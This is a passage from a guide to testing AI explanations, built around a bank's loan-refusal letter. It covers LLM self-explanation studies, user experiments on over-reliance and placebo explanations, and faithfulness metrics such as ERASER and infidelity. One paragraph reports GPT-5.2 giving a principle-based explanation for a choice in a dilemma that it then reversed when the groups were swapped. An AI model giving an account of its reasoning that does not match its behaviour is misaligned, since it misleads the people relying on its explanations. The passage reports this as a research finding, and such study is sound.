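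These gains may not come from learning about the model. The prompts printed in the paper contain the questions and the first answer, but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives the predictor some of the text it needs for the second question, even if it reveals nothing about how the small model works. Step-by-step reasoning has the same problem. One model's reasoning improved predictions of that model by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two by an average of 18.2. The gain from the top sentence also depended on the predictor, falling from 16.9 points with GPT-5-mini to 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

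#### Models that explain themselves

A language model can also explain its own answers, without a separate method to calculate contributions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested these self-explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions had a form similar to loan decisions. The model read a short description of a person, such as a patient's age, symptoms and cholesterol, and gave a yes/no answer with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar person who differed in at most two features. The test used 7,000 such pairs, nearly all from real datasets on subjects such as health, work and income, with some moral dilemmas.

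The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

With self-explanations, accuracy for GPT-5.2 rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, about 35% of the possible 27.5-point gain. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%, so self-explanations helped in every case but left most of the errors in place.

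Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its explanation was that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

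Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher with self-explanations, which the researchers see as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own workings. But the substitutes still produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit comes from having a reasonable explanation of the answer, whichever model writes it. A customer could find such an explanation helpful and still learn little that is specific to the model that made the decision.

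#### What this shows about laypeople

When a language model predicts better with an explanation, the text contains useful information, but a loan applicant may not be able to find and use it. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two stronger predictors gained about 5 points from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12. These figures don't show how much a person would gain.

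In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and language models to predict a "robot's" answers to yes/no questions, before and after seeing its explanation of a related answer. The explanations improved both groups' predictions. This is encouraging for written explanations, but the study did not test feature lists.

Language models may also hardly use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, on cases balanced so that always giving the true category would score 50%. Given only a description of the task and the category names, the language models still scored above 70% on several datasets. Adding explanations, including LIME's, changed few of their answers.

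Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" stopped the predictors from solving the task directly, but it let an explanation help just by revealing which category each label stood for. A dummy explanation that did only this beat all the real explanations tested. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden category names, and testing on more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

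Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that language models' answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. They advise checking the models against human answers for every new use. Even *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the testing method that Poché and colleagues examined, describes it as an approximation that can justify later studies with people. A bank could reasonably use a language model to discard weak drafts of its letter, but it would still need to test the final version on people like its applicants.

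### A test for the loan letter

A counterfactual test of the loan letter could show two groups the same refused applications but give only one group the reasons. Both groups would then predict the outcome after a stated change. The bank often can't balance the cases by whether the model was right, because it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It can instead choose the changes so that half of them lead to approval. Some changes should also have effects that go against common sense, such as a $6,000 pay rise adding only two points. Otherwise people can do well just by knowing that banks prefer high incomes and low debts.

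A forced prediction doesn't show whether readers noticed what an explanation leaves out, and people have been found to overlook such omissions. If a letter gives two reasons and no scores, readers can't tell from it whether a lower balance would be enough. The right response to the letter is therefore "cannot tell", even when the right prediction of the model is "refused". The test can require a prediction first and then ask whether the letter gave enough information to be sure. Among readers who predict wrongly, those who feel sure have misread the letter, and those who know that it doesn't settle the matter have understood it.

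The groups need to be larger than in most published studies. If each person answers one question, a study needs about 350 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. Asking each person several questions reduces this number, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

A third group could receive deliberately wrong reasons, to check whether the test can detect an unfaithful letter. If applicants predict equally well from true and false reasons, they are probably relying on what they already believe about banks. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used a similar design, teaching people to predict a classifier from heatmaps that overlapped the truly relevant part of a graph by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

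## Testing whether the display improves people's decisions

People can learn to predict a model's output and still use the model badly. A bank clerk who knows that the model takes off 14 points for a missed payment can predict scores well, but may not notice that an applicant's missed payment is a clerical error. A good display should help the clerk follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

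Suppose the model gives the right recommendation on 85 of 100 applications. Staff who always follow it make 85 correct decisions. Each wrong recommendation they reject adds one, and each right recommendation they reject takes one away. With invented figures, four displays might compare like this:

| Effect of the display | Wrong recommendations rejected (of 15) | Right recommendations rejected (of 85) | Correct decisions |
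|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 3 | 5 | 83 |
| Staff trust everything | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Staff distrust everything a little more | 9 | 20 | 74 |
| Staff can tell good from bad | 9 | 5 | 89 |

The display that makes staff trust every output raises the number of correct decisions from 83 to 85, even though staff learn nothing from it and accept all 15 of the model's mistakes. Researchers call following a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a right one under-reliance. A test needs to count these errors separately, because the total number of correct decisions can hide either one.

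### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on this question, in which 3,800 laypeople recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers published their main hypotheses before collecting data.

The apartments were in one New York neighbourhood, and everyone saw the same eight facts about each, such as its size and its distance from the subway. The model was a weighted sum. In the first experiment, it used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden, which gave four groups. A fifth group had no model.

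The researchers picked apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded price. With one exception, described below, the four groups therefore saw the same prediction for each apartment, and any difference in their behaviour had to come from the presentation. The version with two visible weights is close to a top-feature display with k = 2, although it showed the model's general weights rather than each feature's contribution to one prediction.

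After practising on ten apartments, people guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve more, saw its prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. The last two apartments were deliberately odd. One was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the two models gave different prices for it, both too high. The researchers made up the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the invented apartment about $700,000 above the same apartment with one bathroom.

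People who saw the two-feature model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Following it would have helped, because the model's estimates were more accurate on average than people's own. They also rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this.

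For the invented apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. For the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price, but people who saw the weights made worse estimates of what the apartment had sold for. The group with no model estimated the sale price better than any group that had a model.

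Three further experiments checked and tried to explain this result:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the invented apartment's price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
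| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

In the third experiment, the researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with visible weights and the eight-feature model with hidden ones. Whether the prediction came from a "model" or a "human expert" made no difference either.

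#### Pointing out the unusual cases

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. Someone multiplying $350,000 by three may not question why a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. Another possible cause was that, in the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights guessed that prediction accurately, so on the odd apartments the number in front of them was too high.

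The fourth experiment removed the guessing step and tested the distraction idea directly. It included two invented apartments, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the smaller one had only 350 square feet. For these two apartments, half the people saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account.

Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices. With the message, both groups moved further from those prices, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. That difference was almost exactly zero for the larger apartment, but the result is less certain for the smaller one (p = .10). The planned tests compared the groups separately with and without the message, and did not test whether the message reduced the difference. Distraction is still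 the most natural explanation, because it also fits the third experiment, where people had looked at each apartment before they saw any weights.

The message worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were odd. A bank would need a separate check that flags applications unlike those in the training data, and could then print a line such as "This applicant has no credit history, so the score is less reliable." Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest such a check. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's, and hiding the model's details until someone asks for them.

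These experiments don't show that all feature lists have this effect. They covered one kind of model and one subject, and participants received a flat payment, so they had less reason to be careful than a loan officer. Of the four versions, the one with eight visible weights was also where participants did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following them and estimating prices. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, but it suggests that a long list of numbers can do more harm than a short one.

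### Placebo explanations

A display can change people's behaviour regardless of the information it contains. People may examine a case more carefully when it comes with a chart, or trust a system more because it appears to provide an explanation. Researchers can separate these effects from the effect of the information by comparing the real display with a placebo explanation, which looks similar but contains no true information about the model.

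Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran an experiment with 796 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw ten pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of an Airbnb listing, and judged which model in each pair would be more accurate on new listings. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right answer.

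For each model, people saw its prediction for one listing, its error, and a bar chart of its top features. The bars came from SHAP, from one of two simple weighted-sum models (ridge or lasso regression), or, as a placebo, from a random number generator. Half the people saw models with 19 numerical features, and the rest saw models with eight more features, including categories such as room type.

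| Source of the bars | Correct, 19 features | Correct, with extra features | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |

On the models with extra features, people with SHAP charts scored 69.5%, which is 9.3 points more than the 60.2% scored by the placebo group, who saw random bars. Without the placebo group, SHAP would have seemed to add 19.5 points, because guessing would give 50%. Dinu and colleagues think that people with useless charts chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions warned against this. That strategy would have been right for five of the ten listings in the first set and six of the ten in the second, very close to the placebo groups' scores.

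Even the remaining 9.3 points may not all come from the explanation. The groups saw different pairs of models, and the better model was much easier to spot in some pairs than in others. With the extra features, the two models behind the SHAP charts had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the New York listings, compared with 0.61 and 0.46 for the ridge pair. With the 19 numerical features, the ridge pair scored 0.448 and 0.440, so the two models were almost equally accurate. A fairer comparison would have used the same two models in every group, just as the apartment experiments used the same predictions in every group.

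The study also varied k, the number of features, from 1 to 19 and found no evidence that it affected how often people chose the better model. The choice of listing mattered far more. The results of a test that uses only a few cases may therefore depend more on those cases than on the display.

### Where explanations did help

Explanations can clearly beat both a placebo and no explanation. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested six ways of highlighting the important parts of an image, with 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and three image classifiers. It used a simulation test, which measures understanding rather than decisions, but its controls are a good model for tests of either.

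People studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without highlighting. They did this three times. While studying, one group saw no explanations, and a placebo group saw highlighting on whatever tends to catch the eye in a picture, regardless of the classifier. Each person was in only one group, so nobody could improve by seeing the same images twice.

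One classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves, much like the one Ribeiro and colleagues built. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The last confused red foxes with kit foxes, and people had to work out when it went wrong. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds for the controls and two of the six methods.

| Explanation during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
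|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both the huskies and the leaves. Grad-CAM was the best for the huskies, but its gain on the leaves was not significant. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues conclude from the placebo that a wrong explanation is worse than none. That fits the results for the huskies and the foxes, but not for the leaves, where the placebo group scored slightly higher than the group without explanations.

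They think the methods failed on the foxes because highlighting shows which part of the image the classifier used but not what about that part mattered. Readers can understand why a patch of snow is highlighted, but a highlighted ear is less clear because both kinds of fox have ears, and the reader can't tell whether the size, shape or colour mattered. Across the three tasks, highlighting helped less when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked alike. Three tasks are too few to confirm the explanation, but builders of other displays can use the idea. "Card balance" tells an applicant which feature the model used, while "You were using 85% of your card limit" also gives its value.

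A method's score on a common automated test of faithfulness did not predict how much it helped people. If anything, the higher-scoring methods helped less. The builder therefore still needs to test the display with users, even when the method does well on an automated test.

### What explanations add to the model's output

When an AI explains its recommendation, most of the benefit comes from the recommendation itself. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people made decisions with a right and a wrong answer. XAI is short for explainable AI. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much scores vary.

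| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Model with explanations, against the model alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

An effect of 0.52 would move an average person from the middle of the group to about the 70th percentile, and an effect of 0.09 to about the 54th. Almost any display will therefore look good in a study that compares an explained model only with having no model.

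The small effect may also be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or from excluding participants afterwards. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not distinguishable from zero. The effect did not differ significantly between feature lists, sets of similar cases and descriptions of what would change the result.

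Even if the average effect is near zero, some displays may help and others may harm, as in the apartment experiments. So a builder who expects a feature list to improve decisions needs evidence for that particular list.

### Newer attempts: chatbots and chosen examples

One response to these results is to let people ask questions. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 42 people who had some work experience. They predicted hourly bike rentals with the help of a model and charts of how each feature affected its predictions. Half could also ask questions of a chatbot built on a language model, while the others had a fixed page of questions and answers.

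The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it would make visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind. People first practised on 16 cases with feedback, then made predictions for new cases without the chatbot or the page. Their average error was 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model alone, so they had learned to correct some of its mistakes.

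The chatbot made no measurable difference. Average errors were 101 bikes with it and 98 without it. The chatbot group answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly and identified 34% of the areas where the model was weak, compared with 47% and 31% for the other group. Kruschel and colleagues expect a larger sample to change little. That is too confident, because a study with about 21 people per group can reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

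Everyone in the study also had both help and charts, so people may have beaten the model because of the feedback, or because they already knew that fewer people cycle in strong winds. The researchers plan a full study that varies the charts, the help and the feedback separately.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, had more success by using feature contributions to choose examples. They showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, along with the digit a model predicted and three examples of that digit. One group saw the examples most similar to the image, according to the model. For the other group, the researchers used LIME and a related method to find the parts of the image that matter most for each digit, then picked examples that were typical in those parts.

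Typical examples make a mistake easier to see, because an image the model got wrong doesn't look like them. The model was wrong on half of the 36 images.

| Measure | Most similar examples | Feature-guided examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong answers (1 to 5, lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right answers (1 to 5, higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
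| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

People became more suspicious of wrong answers but not of right ones, which is the result a builder should hope for. Their ratings of trust, satisfaction and helpfulness did not change significantly, so the improvement would not have shown up in a satisfaction survey. Every group saw examples, so the study shows that one way of choosing them works better than another, but not whether showing examples works better than showing none.

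People in this study never saw a list of features. A bank could try something similar by showing staff the three approved applicants who best match the usual pattern on the features that count most. An applicant who looks nothing like them would stand out.

### Weaknesses of published user studies

Like these studies, many other user studies of explainable AI lack control groups. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 607 explainable AI papers that included user studies. Most did not compare the explanation with a baseline or placebo, did not discuss their limitations and were hard to replicate. The participants and tasks often differed greatly from the people and situations the explanations were meant for.

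Moshkovitz and colleagues trace such problems to researchers proposing methods before defining what the explanations are for. Of the 617 conference papers they counted, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. Without a stated goal, no study can show that a method has failed. The team wants researchers to name the task and the user first, then measure whether people do the task better, instead of asking whether they find the explanation plausible or satisfying.

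They also consider the objection that useful methods often come before theory, as happened in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the quality of its predictions, which kept improving, while explanation methods have no equivalent measure. Practitioners' opinions can't serve as one. In their survey, 76.5% of practitioners said explanation methods had helped them at least moderately, but many of the same people did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

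Some automated measures could still save effort. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose checking with real users that a measure predicts performance on a particular task before using it to compare designs for that task. For the loan letter, the bank would have to show that letters with higher automated scores help staff catch more mistakes.

### A design to copy

A bank can test whether a list of reasons helps its staff by randomly assigning them to four groups that all decide the same applications.

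| Group | What staff see | What a comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The application | |
| 2 | The application and the model's recommendation | The value of the recommendation |
| 3 | The same, with placebo reasons | The effect of having any reasons at all |
| 4 | The same, with the real reasons | The value of the information in the reasons |

The placebo reasons should look exactly like real ones. The bank can pick two features at random and print them in the usual wording with the applicant's true values. Staff still learn something about the applicant from these lines, but nothing about what the model relied on. The bank should run the test on old applications, so that no customer receives false reasons, and tell staff afterwards what they saw.

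The test cases must include some wrong recommendations from the model, and the bank must know which ones are wrong. It can use past loans, because it knows whether those customers repaid, or plant mistakes, such as a mistyped income. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the Kannada study, staff may learn to distrust the model more than they would at work. With a realistic error rate, each person needs to see more applications, or the bank needs more people. The cases should also be varied, because the individual listing mattered so much in the Airbnb study.

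Staff should approve or refuse each application, and the bank should report the share of wrong recommendations each group rejected and the share of right ones it followed. The bank can ask staff about trust and clarity at the end, but their answers can't replace these figures. It could also ask half of each group to decide before seeing the recommendation, to test whether deciding first helps them notice unusual cases.

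Applicants have to decide what to do next, so the test could ask them to choose between actions such as paying down the card, closing an old account or disputing an entry on the credit report. The bank can calculate how each action would affect the score, and therefore which answer is best.

Before the experiment starts, the bank should decide the smallest improvement worth having and calculate the sample size from that. For their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a small pilot and then chose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely people followed the model. If each person gets one overall score, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 people per group. For an effect of 0.09, the average Haag found, it requires about 1,900 per group.

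Few banks can spare that many loan officers. A smaller test can still show whether a display does serious harm or has a large benefit, and the bank should state this limit in its plan. As with hand-picked cases, the bank should also write down the main comparison and the rules for excluding people before the test begins.

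## Testing whether the display matches the model

A list of reasons can help staff make better decisions even if it misrepresents how the model reached its score. To test the list's faithfulness to the model, the builder changes the application, runs the model again, and checks whether the score moves as the list implies. This needs no participants, so it costs far less than a user study. But different versions of the test can give opposite results for the same list.

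### Removing the listed features, or keeping only them

*ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for testing explanations of text models, defines two measures. In both, s(x) is the model's score for case x, with higher scores favouring the decision, and R is the set of listed features.

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the features in R removed)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the features in R kept)

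Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls when the listed features are removed, so a high value is good. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the listed features are kept, so a low value is good, despite the name.

A credit model needs a value in every field, so the tester "removes" a feature by giving it the reference's value. In the small risk model used earlier, a missed payment adds 3 points, a high card balance adds 1, and a high balance together with a short credit history adds a further 2. The refused applicant has all three and scores 6. A letter with room for two reasons could contain any of these pairs:

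| Listed reasons | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, high balance | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Missed payment, short history | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| High balance, short history | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first pair, which the Shapley calculation also ranked highest, scores best on both measures. Removing it takes away all 6 points, and keeping only that pair leaves 4. Its two Shapley contributions, 3 and 2, add up to 5, halfway between those results. The figures differ because the balance and the history share 2 points, which are lost if either feature is removed but which the Shapley calculation splits between them.

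A comprehensiveness of 6 out of 6 sounds better than it is, because two features chosen at random would average 4.7. *ERASER* therefore reports the same measures for random word scores. It also avoids depending on a single k by removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and averaging the results. These are its figures for a model that classifies film reviews, where the score is the probability of the predicted class:

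| Source of the word scores | Match with words people had marked | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (weights inside the network) | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients (response to tiny changes) | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's words matched people's choices only slightly better than random words did, but they scored best on both tests of faithfulness. Someone who chose a method by how sensible its highlights looked would have ranked LIME last of the three.

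Researchers use the two measures on tables as well as text. *CID* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2025) used them on diabetes and heart-disease records to compare a new method with SHAP, LIME and a method based on counterfactuals.

### Checking the numbers behind the list

The third measure, infidelity, tests the contributions themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined it as the average squared gap between the change in score that the contributions predict and the change that occurs:

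infidelity = E[ (Iᵀφ − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

I is a change to the input, φ is the list of contributions, and E is the average over the changes the tester considers meaningful. When each feature is either left alone or switched to the reference, Iᵀφ is the sum of the switched features' contributions. Lower infidelity means the contributions match the model's behavior more closely.

The risk model allows seven such changes. The table compares the Shapley contributions (3, 2 and 1) with those LIME gave with a very narrow kernel (3, 3 and 2).

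| Switched to the reference | Actual fall | Shapley prediction | LIME prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| High balance | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Short history | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment and balance | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Payment and history | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Balance and history | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Whether LIME or the Shapley values have the lower infidelity depends on which changes the tester includes. If the tester switches only one feature at a time, LIME has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.67. Over all seven changes, LIME has 1.14 and the Shapley values have 0.57.

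Yeh and colleagues proved that several well-known methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes. They also proved that, for one weighting of the changes, the contributions with the lowest infidelity are the Shapley values. If a bank calculates Shapley values and then tests them with that weighting, it only confirms that its software calculated them correctly. A fair test needs changes that the bank chose for another reason, such as corrections that applicants often make.

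Infidelity also needs a number for every feature, so it can test the calculation behind a refusal letter but not a letter that lists two reasons without numbers.

Yeh and colleagues also measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is desirable, but a stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. For example, a letter that gives every applicant the same two reasons is perfectly stable, even if the model based its decisions on other features.

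### When the measures disagree

Suppose another risk model adds a total of 4 points if an applicant has a bankruptcy (A), a court judgment for debt (B), or both. It adds 1 point for many recent credit applications (C). An applicant with all three scores 5, and the letter can list only one reason.

| Reason given | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A: bankruptcy | 0 | 1 |
| B: court judgment | 0 | 1 |
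| C: recent applications | 1 | 4 |

Removing the bankruptcy (A) doesn't change the score, because the court judgment (B) keeps the penalty in place. Removing the recent applications (C) takes off one point, so C is the best single reason by comprehensiveness. By sufficiency, A and B tie for best, because either alone is enough for 4 of the 5 points. The best choice still depends on the measure when the explanation gives two reasons. Comprehensiveness is highest for A with B, while sufficiency is best for A with C, which together give the full score.

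Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, see this as a flaw in removal tests, which rate a feature as useless although the model used it. Shanklin and colleagues take a different view. They rebuilt eight published criteria in a common form and found that each one makes three choices: which altered cases to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The eight fall into three groups:

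- **Correspondence.** The contributions should predict or track changes in the score, as in infidelity.
- **Dependence.** Disturbing the listed features should move the score, as in comprehensiveness.
- **Retained support.** The listed features should support the score by themselves, as in sufficiency, or disturbing the other features should leave it alone.

They also constructed a model with four features and a score of 20, for which a different explanation scores best on each of the three main measures. When features are removed one at a time, infidelity is zero for contributions of 12, 3, 2 and 1, because the score falls by exactly those amounts. But removing the two features with the smallest contributions together lowers the score by 19 points, and removing the top two together lowers it by only 14.

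Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, but that it leaves open what a list of features means. The list has to be accurate about the model, but "bankruptcy" on a letter could mean that the refusal depended on the bankruptcy or that the bankruptcy was enough on its own for a refusal. Only the purpose of the display can settle which meaning is intended, and therefore which test the display should pass. They apply this argument to credit refusals, which a later section covers.

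The bankruptcy example supports them. Both sets of figures are correct, but they measure different things. Comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant deciding what to correct, who needs to know what would change the score. Sufficiency is more useful to a manager checking that a refusal had adequate grounds. Builders could abuse this argument by running all eight tests and then choosing a purpose that suits the best result, so the bank should write down the purpose and the measure before running the tests.

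Calculating both measures takes little effort. When a list scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, a feature left off the list probably gives the model much the same information as one on it. The applicant may need to hear about both features.

### Models with a known answer

Testers can avoid choosing between measures by using a model whose important features they already know and counting how many of those features appear on the list. *Recall* is the share of the model's important features that are on the list, and *precision* is the share of listed features that are important to the model.

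Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, making sure that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME, also limited to ten words, recovered over 90% of the words that mattered for both kinds of model. The simpler word-removal method from their user study did much worse on the trees because, as in the bankruptcy problem, removing a single word often changes nothing.

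High recall on small models doesn't guarantee high recall elsewhere. *Hide&Seek* (2026) tested several methods on artificial data in which the important features vary from case to case. In one dataset, SHAP's lists of five contained 72% of the important features, and 38% of the entries were wrong. LIME's lists contained 54% of the important features, and 51% of the entries were wrong. Cutting the lists to three features lowered recall to 46% for SHAP and 30% for LIME, but the share of wrong entries fell only to 34% and 50%. The paper promotes a rival method, which had 99% recall and 4% wrong entries. The paper's answer key is also questionable, because it contains the features that determined the outcomes in the data, and a trained model may have relied on others.

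#### Forcing the model to use a planted feature

The same doubt affects planted defects such as the Tuesday applications, because the spare model may not have learned them.

Zhou, Ribeiro and colleagues found a way to rule this out. They first weaken the link between the original data and the outcomes by keeping each outcome with probability r and flipping it otherwise. A model that ignores the planted feature can be right at most max(r, 1 − r) of the time, apart from luck. With r = 0.5, the original features don't help predict the new outcomes. They then add the planted feature according to the new outcomes, so any model that clearly beats 50% on new cases must be using it. In the loan example, the bank would assign "repaid" or "defaulted" by tossing a coin, then change the application day to Tuesday for all the defaulters and to other days for everyone else.

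One study tested heatmap explanations on photographs of similar-looking birds, adding a watermark, a blur or one of three other alterations to one class. Of 100 models, 70 were over 95% accurate, so they relied almost entirely on the altered part of the image. A faithful heatmap should put close to 100% of its weight there. SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69%, but the altered part covered 40% of the image on average, so a random heatmap would have scored about 40%. The methods, which included LIME, often detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. A credit model can also rely on something missing, such as the lack of a mortgage, so testers should plant some features that matter when present and others that matter when absent.

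Attention weights did even worse. In beer reviews where only the choice between "a" and "the" revealed the label, a model was over 97% accurate, but just 8.6% of its attention weight fell on these words, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted telltale words, or shortcuts, in the training data of text classifiers and found that versions of a method that others had dismissed could beat the recommended ones. According to *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), success in that experiment also varied with the type of shortcut. A builder should therefore test the exact settings that the display will use, in the kind of "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues recommend before applying a method to the real model.

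Real models seldom rely on one feature alone. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a separate classifier at each level. As the classifiers rely more on the block, a good explanation method should give less weight to the real content of the image. Builders who don't want to train models can use *XAI-Units* (2025), a software package that includes hand-built models for tabular data.

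### Scrambling the model

A list of features that describes what a model learned should change if that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heatmaps in two ways. In the first test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. In the second, they trained a new network on data with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers. In both tests, they compared the new heatmaps with the originals.

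When the researchers randomized the model's weights, the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which are crisp and attractive, barely changed, and neither did those from a combination of it with Grad-CAM. Both closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a model. Judging heatmaps by eye was unreliable. Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several parts of the network had been randomized, although its ranking of positive and negative contributions bore almost no relation to the original.

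Later work has made the test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two deeper objections:

- **Noise passes.** The test rewards heatmaps that stop resembling each other. A method that returned random dots each time would get close to the best possible score while explaining nothing.
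- **Some similarity is correct.** Suppose the network's early layers ignore a patch of grass. The later layers can't use it, whether their weights are learned or random, so a faithful heatmap leaves the grass blank both times.

They also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients when they covered up the highlighted parts of an image and measured the effect on the output. They advise against using the scrambling test alone to rank or reject methods.

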